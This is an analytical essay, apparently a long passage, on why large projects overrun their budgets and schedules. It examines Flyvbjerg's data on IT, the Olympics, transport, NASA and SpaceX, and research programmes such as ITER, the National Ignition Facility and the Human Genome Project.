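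### Which projects are missing from the data?

The IT researchers approached 367 firms, and only 29 agreed to share their records. Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect firms that keep good records and are willing to share them to manage projects better than average, so the true overruns would be worse. Almost half of the sample came from US federal agencies through freedom of information requests, which the agencies could not simply decline, so comparing the two halves partly checks for that bias. Their tails did not differ significantly (p = 0.65), but public-sector projects had a higher mean cost, at 2.1 times the estimate compared with 1.4 in the private sector. That could mean the firms that volunteered perform better than the rest, but public projects may also be harder to control.

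The sample leaves out cancelled projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that including them would make the results worse, since cancelled projects are usually in serious trouble. They are probably right if the measure is what those projects would have cost to complete. If it is money actually spent, the effect could go either way, because a project cancelled early may have used only part of its budget.

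Cancellation hardly affects the Olympics data, since Denver is the only host to have withdrawn after winning a bid. Missing data is a larger problem, because the researchers found no reliable figures for 11 Games. They suspect that some hosts preferred to hide their costs, which would make the recorded overruns too low. In the transport data, managers may also have provided whichever combination of estimate and final cost made their project look best.

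All of these arguments come from the researchers who collected the data, and most of them imply that overruns are even larger than the data show. At least one effect could make the data overstate overruns instead. Notorious overruns attract audits and parliamentary inquiries, which produce the detailed records researchers need, while projects that met their budgets may leave few records. The strength of this effect is unknown.

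Outsiders can't easily investigate such questions, because most of the data are confidential. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agreed with their critics that public data would be better, but explained that sources often insist on non-disclosure agreements. The Olympic study is an exception because it lists every overrun, so anyone can refit its curves and compare them with the actual overruns. Researchers outside the group can't do this for the 4,677 IT projects.

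### Independent data

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited a 2016 report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which concluded that most Australian transport projects finish close to their announced costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the report's two data sets in their reply. The institute's researchers collected the first, which has 51 projects, of which 65% went over budget, and a mean overrun of 52%. The second came from a consultancy's database of 542 projects, of which 34% went over budget, with a mean overrun of 24%.

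The second set suggests a concentration similar to the one in IT. If the other projects came in on budget, the third that overran must have exceeded their budgets by about 70% on average. But the institute had removed 56 projects with overruns larger than any in the smaller set. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors objected that this cut off the tail that a study of overruns should measure.

The objection is fair, but the removed projects, about 10% of the database, are puzzling. If 10% of Australian projects really had overruns that large, the chance of finding none in a sample of 51 would be less than 1%. So either the two sets cover quite different kinds of project, or some of the extreme values in the database were mistakes.

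Other choices by the institute lowered its figures. It measured overruns mainly from contract award. For the 68% of projects without early cost data, it assumed no early overrun, and it acknowledged that its totals might be too low as a result. The Australian data therefore support the view that a minority of projects have large overruns, but they can't provide a reliable α.

Software projects provide some independent evidence on delays. In their review of earlier research, Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a study by Little of 106 projects at a single company. The projects took twice as long as estimated on average, and the worst overran by close to 700%. Little concluded that a lognormal distribution described the delays better than a normal one. The sample is too small to rule out a Pareto tail, but it shows that very long delays can occur even in an organisation that builds software repeatedly.

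## Why do repeatable projects have thinner tails than one-off projects?

A solar farm consists of many identical panels, while a nuclear reactor is a single large object that produces nothing until all of it works. In *Four Ways to Scale Up*, Flyvbjerg (2021) argues that this kind of difference largely determines whether a big project succeeds. He recommends modular, fast ventures and warns against bespoke, slow ones.

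That advice combines several features that can occur separately. A project may repeat the same unit many times, keep faults from spreading between units, finish quickly, or leave its sponsor free to stop. Each feature could thin the tail in a different way, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Learning and averaging

Flyvbjerg traces his interest in repetition to a programme he helped plan, which built 20,000 schools and classrooms in Nepal. The planners used three basic designs and chose one for each village according to the slope of the mountain. Builders covered 19 of the country's 75 districts in the first year and carried their experience from each district to the next. Flyvbjerg reports that the programme finished years ahead of schedule. As one of its planners, he is hardly a neutral judge, but the case shows how the mechanism is supposed to work.

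Suppose 100 schools share a design with faulty foundations. If builders discover the fault on the first school, they rebuild it and correct the drawings for the other 99. Even if rebuilding costs as much as a whole school, it adds only 1% to the budget. A dam has one foundation, so the same mistake could add a large fraction of the dam's cost to its budget. The saving depends on building the schools in sequence, because builders working on all 100 at once would repeat the mistake in every one.

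Small units also limit the loss from a single failure. Planet Labs lost 26 of its Dove satellites when a rocket exploded in 2014. Each had cost less than $1 million, including launch and operations, and the company soon replaced them. By contrast, NASA's Mars Observer took 17 years to plan and develop and cost more than $1.3 billion. Controllers lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022, *How to Solve Big Problems*).

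Repetition helps even if nobody learns anything, because errors that differ from unit to unit partly cancel out. If the cost of each unit misses its estimate by an independent random amount with standard deviation s, the standard deviation for N units together, as a share of their total estimate, is

s/√N

With s = 50% and 100 units, the uncertainty about the total is only 5%. But some errors affect every unit, such as a rise in the price of steel. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two units, the formula becomes

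s√(ρ + (1−ρ)/N)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between units, using 100 units reduces the uncertainty from 50% to about 23%, and adding more cannot bring it below about 22%. The Dove satellites were separate units, but 26 of them were on the same rocket.

Averaging also gives less protection against extreme overruns when the individual units have fat tails. If the units are independent and have a Pareto tail with exponent α, dividing a project into N of them reduces the chance of a given very large percentage overrun by a factor of roughly N^(α−1). For 100 units, that factor is 10,000 if α is 3, but only about four if α is 1.3, the main value fitted to IT projects.

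Repeating a kind of work does not always seem to reduce overruns. *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2004) reports that overruns on roads, railways, bridges and tunnels had not decreased in 70 years. The 2022 study of IT overruns by Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference in tails between organisations that contributed several projects and those that contributed only one (p = 0.49). The number of projects an organisation contributed is a rough measure of its experience, but the result gives no sign that doing many IT projects is enough to thin the tail.

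### How faults spread between components

When a solar panel fails, a technician can replace it while the rest of the farm keeps producing power. At Monju, a prototype fast-breeder reactor in Japan, one failed part could stop the whole plant. In August 2010 a 3.3-ton refuelling machine fell into the reactor vessel and bent, so it no longer fitted through the lid. Engineers didn't get it out until June 2011.

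A simple calculation shows why connections between parts matter so much. Suppose each faulty component causes faults in m others on average. One fault leads to m more, those lead to m², and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1−m)

This comes to 2 faults for m = 0.5 and 10 for m = 0.9. If m is above 1, the sum has no limit, and a single fault can spread through much of the system. If m is exactly 1, most faults still die out quickly, but in a system that never runs out of components, the number affected has a Pareto tail with an α of 0.5. Standard interfaces lower m, which helps most when m is close to 1.

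Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that this kind of spreading causes the fat tail in IT. They borrow a model of forest fires from physics, in which lightning strikes one patch of trees and the fire spreads to every neighbouring patch that has trees. How far it burns depends on how the patches connect. Some physical systems drift towards the threshold by themselves, which physicists call self-organised criticality. Flyvbjerg's team argues in the 2022 study that IT systems do something similar, because developers add unplanned connections as they respond to changing requirements.

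To test the idea, the researchers simulated an IT project with 300 components, a number based on a European bank whose investment division used 273 applications. Each component was supposed to cost one unit. About half (148) had no connections to others, 150 had between one and five, one had 25, and one had 75. In each run, the program

1. drew the connections at random,
2. chose one component to go wrong,
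3. gave it an extra cost of between 0.1 and 280 units, with every value equally likely,
4. gave the same extra cost to every component connected to it, then to those connected to them, until there were no more connections to follow, and
5. divided the total cost by the planned 300 units.

After 5,000 runs, the best-fitting Pareto tail had an α of 1.5, not far from the 1.3 in the real data. A statistical test narrowly failed to reject the Pareto form (p = 0.07).

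Without connections between components, faults could add at most 280 units to a plan of 300, so no project could cost more than about 1.93 times its estimate. Every larger overrun in the simulation must therefore come from faults that spread. The program drew each component's extra cost from a uniform distribution, which has no fat tail.

The simulation resembles real IT projects less well in other respects. The real Pareto tail starts at twice the estimate, but the simulated one starts at 28.7 times. About 18% of simulated projects cost at least that much, whereas the curve fitted to real projects implies that only about 0.3% do. The upper limit of 280 units for a single component seems generous, because it comes from the worst overrun of an entire project in the data. The simulation also uses a fixed number of connections, averaging 1.5 per component. This is above the threshold, so the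 simulation cannot show whether real systems drift towards it. It does show that connections can turn ordinary faults into extreme overruns, but we don't know how much of the real IT tail arises this way.

### Longer projects are exposed to more shocks

Suppose that each year of a project multiplies its expected final cost by a random factor, whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the factors are independent, the final cost is lognormal, with

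σ = 0.2√T

after T years. Assuming no general drift upwards, the chance that the project costs more than twice its estimate is about 0.03% after one year and nearly 10% after seven. After four years σ reaches 0.4, the point above which Taleb considers a lognormal distribution fat-tailed. After seven it is 0.53, almost exactly the value fitted to the Olympics, which hosts plan seven to eleven years ahead. The shocks in this example are arbitrary, but it shows that ordinary yearly uncertainty could produce as wide a spread as the Games have. It could not explain why every host's estimate was too low.

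Transport projects provide the best-known measurement. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had data on duration for 111 of their 258 projects. They excluded those that took 13 years or longer, which did not fit the pattern, and obtained

overrun (%) = 0.4 + 4.64 × years

from the remaining 101. A two-year project would therefore overrun by about 10% on average, and a ten-year project by 47%. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly increase is 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points. When the researchers allowed for differences between Europe, North America and the rest of the world, it fell to 3.28 points, with an interval of 0.6 to 6.0.

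Other samples give similar results. In the Netherlands, *Different Cost Performance* (2013) found an increase of 3.74 points per year across 78 projects, and Budzier and Flyvbjerg found 4.2 points for public-sector IT. However, the much larger IT sample of 2022 showed no significant difference in overruns between short, medium and long projects (p = 0.93).

It is less clear that the extra time causes the extra cost. The transport study measured duration from the decision to build until the project opened, so the measured duration includes any delay. If a tunnel floods during construction, it will be both late and more expensive, so delay and cost will be correlated even if the delay itself adds no cost. The correlation alone can't support Flyvbjerg and colleagues' calculation that each year of delay adds $46 million to the cost of a $1 billion project.

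The Dutch study partly addresses the problem by examining delay separately. Each year of delay was associated with an additional 3.55 points of overrun, but this was not statistically significant, and delay explained only about 2% of the variation. Total duration was the better predictor. If bad events that cause delays were the whole explanation, delay should predict overruns at least as well as total duration does.

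Duration accounted for only 12% of the variation in overruns in the transport study. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that, after accounting for duration, it didn't matter whether a project was a road, a railway, or a bridge or tunnel, but this seems too strong. Rail projects took about two years longer than roads on average, which would account for nine percentage points of overrun at 4.64 points per year, but the gap between their average overruns in the full sample was 25 points. These results are also all about average overruns, and a longer project could have a higher average without having a fatter tail.

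Modular projects can be very quick to build. The London Array, an offshore wind farm with 175 turbines, took just over two years to construct. By 2018, builders needed less than a year for an extension of similar capacity at Walney, off the west coast of England. Flyvbjerg says onshore wind is faster still. If speed thins the tail, onshore farms should have fewer extreme overruns than offshore ones, but we can't check this with the Oxford table because it has only one row for wind.

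### Lock-in

A sponsor who can stop a failing project has a way to limit its cost. For a Pareto distribution that starts at the estimate itself, with α = 1.2 (one of the values fitted to the Olympics), the average project costs six times its estimate. Now suppose that sponsors always abandon a project once it has cost three times the estimate. Average spending is then the starting value plus the earlier integral, cut off at 3:

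1 + ∫ x^(−1.2) dx, with x running from 1 to 3

This is about twice the estimate. The sponsors save two-thirds of the money, but about 27% of them get nothing for what they spent.

Olympic hosts cannot do this. Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2020) give six reasons why small disturbances grow into very large overruns at the Games, and four of them concern the host's inability to respond.

- **The decision is hard to reverse.** Once a city has won the bid, it has to keep paying even if it would rather withdraw.
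- **The date is fixed.** Most sponsors can save money by accepting a delay, but an Olympic host can't.
- **The host signs a blank cheque.** It must legally cover any overrun, so the International Olympic Committee, which sets the requirements, has little reason to keep costs down.
- **The specifications are tight.** The committee and the sports federations decide what each event needs, so the host cannot build a shorter running track or a simpler bobsleigh run.

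The other two reasons are the long planning horizon, which exposes the Games to more shocks, and "Eternal Beginner Syndrome", the study's term for the hosts' inexperience. The Games move to a new city each time, so the organisers have usually never run them before, and what the last host learned is of limited use to them.

A financial reserve could compensate for some of this rigidity, but Olympic reserves have been small. London's bid for the 2012 Games included a 4.3% reserve, and the overrun was about 18 times as large. Flyvbjerg and colleagues add that when the reserve runs out, managers have to spend time raising money and answering criticism in the press, so construction suffers and further overruns follow.

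All of this is plausible, but we can't test it with the Olympic data, because every Games has all six features and we can't tell which of them matter. A fixed date is evidently not necessary for a fat tail, since sponsors can delay a nuclear plant and the average overrun for nuclear plants within the tail is about the same as for the Games. The freedom to stop a project also helps only if the sponsor uses it. Construction of the Monju reactor began in 1986, but the Japanese government didn't close it until 2016, by which time it had spent $12 billion and the reactor had supplied electricity for about one hour.

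### NASA and SpaceX

Differences between solar farms and the Olympics could have many causes other than structure. For a closer comparison, Ansar and Flyvbjerg collected data on 203 space missions, 181 by NASA between 1963 and 2019 and 22 by SpaceX between 2002 and 2021. They regard NASA's missions as one-off designs and SpaceX's as repeated use of a platform, a set of shared parts and interfaces that the company improves in small steps. They compared cost, cost overruns, speed, schedule overruns and the number of launches per year.

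| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with data on cost overruns | 118 | 16 |
| Mean cost overrun | 90% | 1.1% |
| Median cost overrun | 46% | 1.5% |
| Standard deviation of cost overruns | 100 points | 10 points |
| Missions with data on schedule overruns | 122 | 15 |
| Mean schedule overrun | 57% | 40% |
| Median schedule overrun | 35% | 29% |
| Average time from decision or contract to first successful launch | 82 months | 49 months |

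The difference in cost overruns is very large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). But the study measures the two organisations from different baselines. It measures NASA's overruns from the estimate at the final investment decision. SpaceX is a private company and does not publish its internal estimates, so the study uses the price it bid for the contract.

Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge that this probably favours SpaceX. They reply that its costs are about a tenth of NASA's, and that it could not have underpriced its contracts tenfold and remained solvent. This supports the claim that SpaceX is cheaper, but is weak evidence about overruns, which depend on how the final cost compares with the estimate. The final cost in the SpaceX data is what the customer paid. They note that NASA had switched to fixed-price contracts, under which the supplier takes on more of the risk.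 SpaceX could therefore have exceeded its internal estimates by 50% on every mission, and the recorded overruns would still be close to zero.

The missions also differed in difficulty. Mars Observer carried eight scientific instruments to another planet, while SpaceX mainly sells transport, and its customers pay for what goes on board. NASA's record begins in 1963, and SpaceX started four decades later, when it could draw on what had been learned since. The study also reports that NASA estimated in 2010 that it would have spent between $1.7 billion and $4 billion to develop SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, on which SpaceX had spent about $390 million. Both figures are for the same rocket, so a harder task can't explain the gap. Again, though, this is a difference in cost, not in how accurately anyone predicted the cost.

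Generalising from one company is also a problem. SpaceX was already an exceptional success when it was selected for the study, and a fair test would include companies that adopted the same strategy and failed.

More surprisingly, SpaceX's schedule overruns did not differ significantly from NASA's (p = 0.48), and all of the SpaceX missions with data were late. With only 15 missions, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. SpaceX took much less time than NASA but was not clearly better at predicting how long its missions would take. Ansar and Flyvbjerg attribute SpaceX's delays to its founder, Elon Musk, who sets very optimistic deadlines to motivate staff and attract customers.

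### What has to repeat?

Builders have completed more pressurised-water reactors than any other kind of nuclear reactor, yet nearly all of those in the Oxford Global Projects data went over budget. They overran by less on average than boiling-water reactors, but if repetition alone thinned tails, they should by now be fairly predictable.

Plant size and the need to finish a reactor before it generates power also seem insufficient to explain nuclear overruns. As noted above, nuclear plants overran whatever their size. Flyvbjerg points out that a dam or a reactor that is 95% finished delivers nothing, whereas a wind farm can sell power from its first turbines. But a coal-fired unit also has to be complete before it generates power, and fossil thermal plants overran by only 18% on average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined the same idea in transport, and their data did not support it. Engineers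 can often open a road or railway in stages but not a bridge, yet railways overran by 45% on average, compared with 34% for bridges and tunnels.

The Olympics suggest that a better explanation is whether the people doing a project have done one like it before. Cities have staged the Games many times, but each host is new to the task. Similarly, a reactor may be the hundredth of its general type and still be the first for its owner, its contractor and the current version of its design. Such a plant is close to first-of-a-kind for the people building it, because they lack the experience that others gained on earlier plants.

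On this view, the number of earlier projects matters less than whether the same team, suppliers and design carry over between them. SpaceX fits this description well. It upgraded the Falcon 9's design in 2013, 2015 and 2018, but each version built on one the company had already flown.

This account fits the cases but makes the theory harder to test. If "repeated" means that the experience actually carried over, people may be tempted to check how well a project went before labeling it. For example, Ansar and Flyvbjerg list Motorola's Iridium satellite network among the big one-off bets, although it could equally be called modular. A convincing test would have someone classify the projects before seeing their costs.

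### Why does IT have the fattest tail?

IT has the fattest tail in the Oxford database, even though software seems ideally suited to repetition. Programmers can copy a tested component for almost nothing and connect it to others through a standard interface.

Part of the answer may be that software is free to copy. A solar developer pays for every panel, so most of the budget goes to predictable, repeated purchases. An IT department pays little for another copy of a program, so most of its budget goes to new work, such as adapting the program to the organisation and connecting it to existing systems. Measured by cost, an IT project may therefore contain much less repetition than it appears to. This argument is based on how software is produced, and the overrun data do not test it.

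In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues review four explanations from earlier research, which Percival summarises:

- **Immaturity:** IT is a young field with weaker standards and fewer established practices than construction.
- **Intangibility:** software has no physical form, so managers find it harder to see progress and easier to accept additions.
- **Unclear goals:** objectives are often vague at the start and change along the way.
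- **Stakeholder resistance:** new systems disrupt how people work and who has power, and those people push back.

The study concludes that its data neither prove nor disprove these four explanations. It adds two of its own, bespoke work and hasty decisions, and argues that both are typical of IT and cause extreme overruns.

Most IT projects keep to their budgets, but a minority overrun enormously. Faults that spread through connected components fit this pattern better than immaturity or unclear goals do, because a fault stays small in an isolated component but can be ruinous in a heavily connected one. Immaturity and unclear goals would seem to make most projects overrun somewhat.

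There is a little evidence on some of the explanations. If immaturity were the main cause, overruns should have shrunk as the field matured. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change between 2002 and 2014 (p = 0.74), though thirteen years may be too short to detect one.

The evidence on bespoke work is mixed. Enterprise resource planning projects, in which organisations usually adapt a standard package, cost 1.3 times their estimates on average in the 2022 data, compared with 2.2 times for projects outside the main categories. This fits the theory, although the tails of the different types did not differ significantly. In the public sector, however, Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that large overruns were more common for standard software (24%) than for IT projects as a whole (18%). A standard package may lose much of its advantage when an organisation has to connect it to existing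 systems.

Individual failures rarely show which explanation is right, because they tend to fit several. The budget of the National Programme for IT, launched in 2002 to digitise England's health service, grew from £2.3 billion to £12.4 billion before the government dismantled the programme. Ansar and Flyvbjerg blame its bespoke design. But the programme also combined patient records, prescriptions, bookings and medical images, and it changed how very large numbers of people worked, so interdependence or resistance could explain the outcome just as well. Researchers have not agreed on an answer either. Coulon, Delisle and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging IS and Project Management*, reviewed 137 articles and found no shared understanding of what makes such projects distinctive.

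### A checklist of features

The table lists features that could make a project's tail thinner. "Moderate" means data on many projects support the link, but other causes could explain it. "Weak" means the support comes from a simulation, a small sample or individual cases. Ideally, someone outside the project should judge whether it has each feature, because planners tend to exaggerate how unique their own projects are. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues call this tendency *Uniqueness Bias* (2024).

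| Feature | Evidence that it thins the tail | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar units | Moderate | Solar and wind farms have few large overruns, but nuclear plants and IT show that a long record of earlier projects is not enough |
| Short time from decision to completion | Moderate for the average overrun, weak for the tail | Three samples give an increase of about four points per year; a larger IT sample shows no difference |
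| Faults stay in the component where they start | Weak | The simulation of 300 components, and the shape of the IT distribution |
| The same team, suppliers and design carry over | Weak | SpaceX, and the contrast with Olympic hosts |
| Freedom to stop, delay or reduce the project | Weak | The Olympics, where no host has this freedom, so there is nothing to compare |
| Standard parts in place of bespoke ones | Mixed | Two IT samples point in opposite directions |
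| Small size | Mixed | Larger bridges and tunnels overran by more, but larger roads and railways did not |
| Usable before it is complete | Mixed | Wind and solar farms fit; transport projects do not |
| A mature field, visible progress, clear goals and willing users | Untested | Proposed for IT, but neither proved nor disproved |

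## Do research programmes overrun like one-off construction projects?

The features in the checklist come mostly from projects whose sponsors knew what the end product would be. Research sponsors only sometimes know this, so three kinds of work need separate treatment.

- **Building an instrument**, such as a telescope. The sponsor knows what to build, and an overrun means the same as it does for a bridge.
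- **Producing a known kind of result at scale**, such as reading a genome with an existing method. The sponsor can count how much is done, so an overrun mostly reflects a wrong guess about the rate of work.
- **Finding out something nobody yet knows how to find out.** Any estimate is a guess about when someone will solve the problem. If the answer comes late, the programme has an overrun. If it never comes, there is no finish to measure from.

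### Telescopes and reactors

The table shows overruns for three large instruments, measured from official baselines. Schedule overruns count from the year of the baseline, and the costs are not adjusted for inflation.

| Instrument | Baseline | Outcome | Cost overrun | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Webb Space Telescope | Set in 2009: $5.0 billion, launch in June 2014 | $9.7 billion, launch in December 2021 | 95% | about 150% |
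| National Ignition Facility | Set in 1995: $2.1 billion, completion in 2002 | $3.5 billion, completion in March 2009 | about 70% | about 100% |
| ITER | Set in 2016: first operation in 2025 | First operation now planned for 2034 | Unknown, at least €5 billion extra | about 100% so far |

The telescope's 95% cost overrun comes from *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. It is far below the 450% quoted earlier, probably because NASA set the baseline in 2009, years into the project, when it already knew about much of the cost growth. Associated Press (2019) reports that the first estimates were as low as $1 billion, with launch in 2007, which would make the overrun about 870%. The later baseline makes the schedule overrun larger, however. Measured from the start of the project, the delay was 58%, but NASA's 2009 plan allowed less than five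 more years, and the telescope needed over twelve.

GAO blames optimistic estimates, small reserves, poor oversight of the contractor and faulty workmanship. Many of the problems appeared only while engineers were joining and testing the parts, which took about ten years. The telescope was too large to unfold inside a chamber that imitates space, so engineers tested its parts and relied on simulations for the whole. In January 2021, nine months before the planned launch, they were still repairing small tears in the sunshield.

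ITER is an international experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. The length of its delay depends on the milestone. According to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), the reactor was originally due to start in 2025 with a brief test at less than 1% of full current. The new plan skips this test and starts in 2034 with a more complete machine. First operation has slipped by nine years, but the first experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel the reactor is being built to test, have slipped by only four, from 2035 to 2039.

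The 2016 baseline was already a revision. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* lists 2016, 2019 and 2020 as earlier dates for first operation, and shows the cost estimate rising from €5 billion in 2001 to about €15 billion in 2010. ITER attributes the latest delay to the pandemic, poor quality control, optimistic planning and first-of-a-kind components that were harder to make than expected.

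Building ITER's vacuum chamber does involve repetition, because it consists of nine similar sectors, and workers fit each with magnets and thermal shielding before lowering it into place. In October 2026, 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула* reported that workers had installed the sixth sector in July, almost half a year early, and that the last should follow in mid-2027 instead of December. The European manufacturers of the final sector also drew on the experience of the Korean firms that made four of the others. Even so, that sector took 16 years to make, and ITER is still due to start operating in 2034.

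Three famous instruments are a biased sample, because people write about the ones that go wrong. GAO's yearly reviews of NASA are more representative, since they cover all projects with an expected cost above $250 million. GAO's *NASA* (2012) examined 15 projects with agreed baselines. Five launched in 2011, and two of those met both their cost and schedule targets. Development of the James Webb telescope was already 140% over budget. The Mars rover Curiosity was 84% over, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Slams JWST, MSL Cost Overruns*, and the two projects made up 51% of the 15 projects' total cost.

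By 2018 the whole portfolio was 27% over its baselines, and launches were delayed by an average of 13 months. But SpaceNews reports that average cost growth and delay had fallen by two-thirds since 2009 in an earlier review of 17 projects that excluded the James Webb telescope. One project can therefore largely determine how the whole portfolio appears to perform, as in the fat-tailed types of construction.

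The 27% is well below the 90% average that Ansar and Flyvbjerg found for 118 NASA missions. Part of the gap is probably because GAO reviews projects still under way, and a project in its second year has had little time to overrun.

### The National Ignition Facility

At the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, the same organisation made estimates for building the instrument and for the research done with it, so the two can be compared. The facility aims 192 laser beams at a small gold cylinder that holds a fuel capsule the size of a peppercorn. The goal is ignition, in which the fuel releases at least as much fusion energy as the lasers deliver.

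The National Ignition Facility took about 14 years to build instead of seven. GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) traces the delay to management. The budget for unexpected costs was too small, and the project manager had little experience of large projects. The head of the laser programme kept assuring Congress that all was well while his staff briefed him on serious problems. However, the facility finished on time and within budget when measured from its last revised baseline, and the Project Management Institute named it the 2010 Project of the Year.

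The laboratory originally expected ignition by 2003, a year after the planned completion. The first shot to achieve it took place on 5 December 2022, as Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022) reports. Counting from 1995, ignition took about 27 years instead of eight, an overrun of roughly 240%. The building's late completion accounts for only seven of the 19 lost years. Once the lasers were ready, scientists needed almost 14 years for a step that the plan had expected to take one. (The Department of Energy told GAO that 2004 was the earliest realistic date, which would make it two.)

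The main obstacles were in the physics. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010) explains that hot gas inside the cylinder can reflect laser light back out or deflect it. The capsule then flattens instead of collapsing evenly, and the fuel may not ignite. Scientists knew about this risk but could not calculate it well enough to say when they would overcome it. Outside experts' forecasts were more accurate than the official schedule. In 2005 a panel warned that ignition by 2010 was unlikely, and in 2010 independent experts doubted that the first attempt would succeed.

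Better management might have saved several years of construction, but it is less clear how many years it could have saved on ignition. This is only one facility, but both overruns involved the same institution and technology, and ignition, which was an open question, overran by more than twice as much as construction.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Its American sponsors planned for it to take 15 years and cost about $3 billion. The international consortium declared the work complete in April 2003, more than two years early, and the American sponsors spent somewhat less than they had budgeted.

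By then, sequencing had become a repeated operation. Laboratories cut the DNA into overlapping fragments, read each in stretches of several hundred letters and joined the stretches by computer. Covering the genome five times at 500 letters per reading takes 30 million readings. A failed reading affected almost nothing else, and a technician could repeat it. The chemistry dated from the 1970s, so the planners did not need anyone to invent a method. They did need sequencing to become much cheaper, so they spent the early years on maps and better machines. Competition from a private company, Celera, also sped up the final years.

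About 8% of the genome was still missing in 2003. Much of it consisted of long repetitive passages, whose fragments looked so alike that computers could not place them. Researchers needed machines that could read far longer stretches, and they did not publish most of the missing part until 2022. If the goal had been every letter, the project would have taken more than 31 years, an overrun of about 110%, even though it finished early on the parts where its method worked.

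The project supports the idea that research can be predictable once the method is settled. But it is a single success, so it can't show how often such programmes overrun, and many people know of it because it went well.

### Weapons development in the 1950s

One of the earliest datasets on development comes from the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force. Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, compared early and late estimates of the production cost of 22 aircraft and missiles. Two analysts separately adjusted the figures for inflation and for changes in the number ordered. The latest estimates averaged 2.4 times the earliest under one set of adjustments and 3.2 times under the other, so the average overrun was between 140% and 220%. (The text gives 240–300%, apparently because it treats the ratios as percentage increases.)

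The median overrun was only about 50%. Thirteen of the 22 systems were in the tail, and their average overrun was about 240% or 360%, depending on the analyst. The rough method used earlier for construction gives an α of 1.8 or 1.5, both between the values for nuclear power and IT. Thirteen systems are far too few to estimate α reliably, but these projects clearly did not have a thin tail.

Marshall and Meckling also had technical experts rate how large an advance each system required:

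| Advance sought | Systems | Mean cost overrun | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 30–40% | −20% to 100% |
| Medium | 6 | 70–80% | −40% to 180% |
| Large | 10 | 240–400% | −20% to 1,370% |

The spread of overruns grew along with the average. Four of the ten most ambitious systems stayed within about 20% of their estimates, while the other six cost 2.7 to 14.7 times as much as first estimated. Three of the four were first estimated unusually late, so the accuracy of those estimates partly reflects what the estimators had already learned. Cargo and tanker aircraft, which mostly used engines and other parts already in service, overran by 20% on average.

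This is the best support in these data for the claim that development is predictable when the method is familiar. But each group is small, and when the experts rated the programmes, they may have known which had gone badly. Marshall and Meckling did make a testable prediction, that the next generation of missiles would overrun about as much as fighters and bombers. Harman (1971), in *Acquisition Cost Experience and Predictability*, found somewhat smaller overruns for weapons of the 1960s than for those of the 1950s, but essentially no change in the underlying process.

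Delays were smaller than cost overruns. The ten systems with usable dates took on average 1.5 times as long as planned, ranging from 1.1 to 2.5. The average delay was two years and the longest was five. Military customers insisted on performance, so when a design fell short, contractors usually spent more money or time to fix it. Contracts that reimbursed all costs gave contractors little reason to avoid optimistic bids.

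Marshall and Meckling deliberately left out basic and exploratory research, such as the work that produced the transistor and the first jet engine, but said they considered it no less uncertain. Even the most ambitious missiles in their sample combined ideas that someone had already tested. For research that starts without a tested idea, the evidence is mostly individual cases such as ignition.

### Kahneman's textbook

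Writing a textbook is a much more familiar task than developing fusion. Yet the psychologist Daniel Kahneman badly misjudged a textbook project, even though his research with Amos Tversky helped to explain why planners are too optimistic. Flyvbjerg and colleagues retell the story in *Uniqueness Bias*.

Kahneman and several colleagues agreed to write a textbook and estimated that it would take about two years, with guesses ranging from one and a half to two and a half. Kahneman then asked the only member with much experience of such books how long they usually took. The colleague could not remember any that had taken less than seven years, and said that about 40% were never finished. The group was alarmed for a few minutes, then carried on as before. Kahneman later wrote that they should have quit. They finished the book after eight years.

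The eight years it took were 300% over the group's own estimate, but only about 14% over the shortest time their colleague could recall. That was near the bottom of the range for books of this kind, so nothing extraordinary had to go wrong. Work whose duration is fairly predictable can therefore overrun by a large percentage if planners ignore the record of similar projects. The group's guesses were close together, but this didn't make them accurate, since even the most pessimistic was more than five years too short.

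It is one anecdote, and the record came from one person's memory. But the 40% of projects that were never finished matter at least as much as the seven years, and most datasets on overruns don't record them.

### How unfinished programmes distort the record

Flyvbjerg and colleagues included only completed projects in the *Uniqueness Bias* sample, as they had in their earlier study of IT. This may exclude relatively few construction projects, but it can exclude most research projects. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, so a sample of approved drugs would leave out most of those tested.

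A short calculation shows how large the effect on a tail can be. Let x be a programme's duration divided by its planned duration, and suppose that x follows a Pareto distribution that starts at 1. Suppose also that every time x doubles, sponsors abandon the same fraction of the programmes still running, without knowing which are close to success. The chance that a programme has escaped abandonment by x is then x^(−β), for some number β. To enter the record at x, a programme must finish at x and must also have survived until then. Multiplying the two gives

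αx^(−α−1) × x^(−β) = αx^(−(α+β)−1)

This is again a Pareto tail, but with an exponent of α + β. The share of programmes that finish is α/(α+β), and so

α in the record = true α ÷ share that finish

If 40% of programmes are never finished, a true α of 1.2 will appear as 2. The finished programmes will have taken twice as long as planned on average, but the average would have been six times as long as planned if sponsors had finished every programme. If sponsors can tell which programmes are furthest from success and abandon those first, the recorded overruns will be even smaller.

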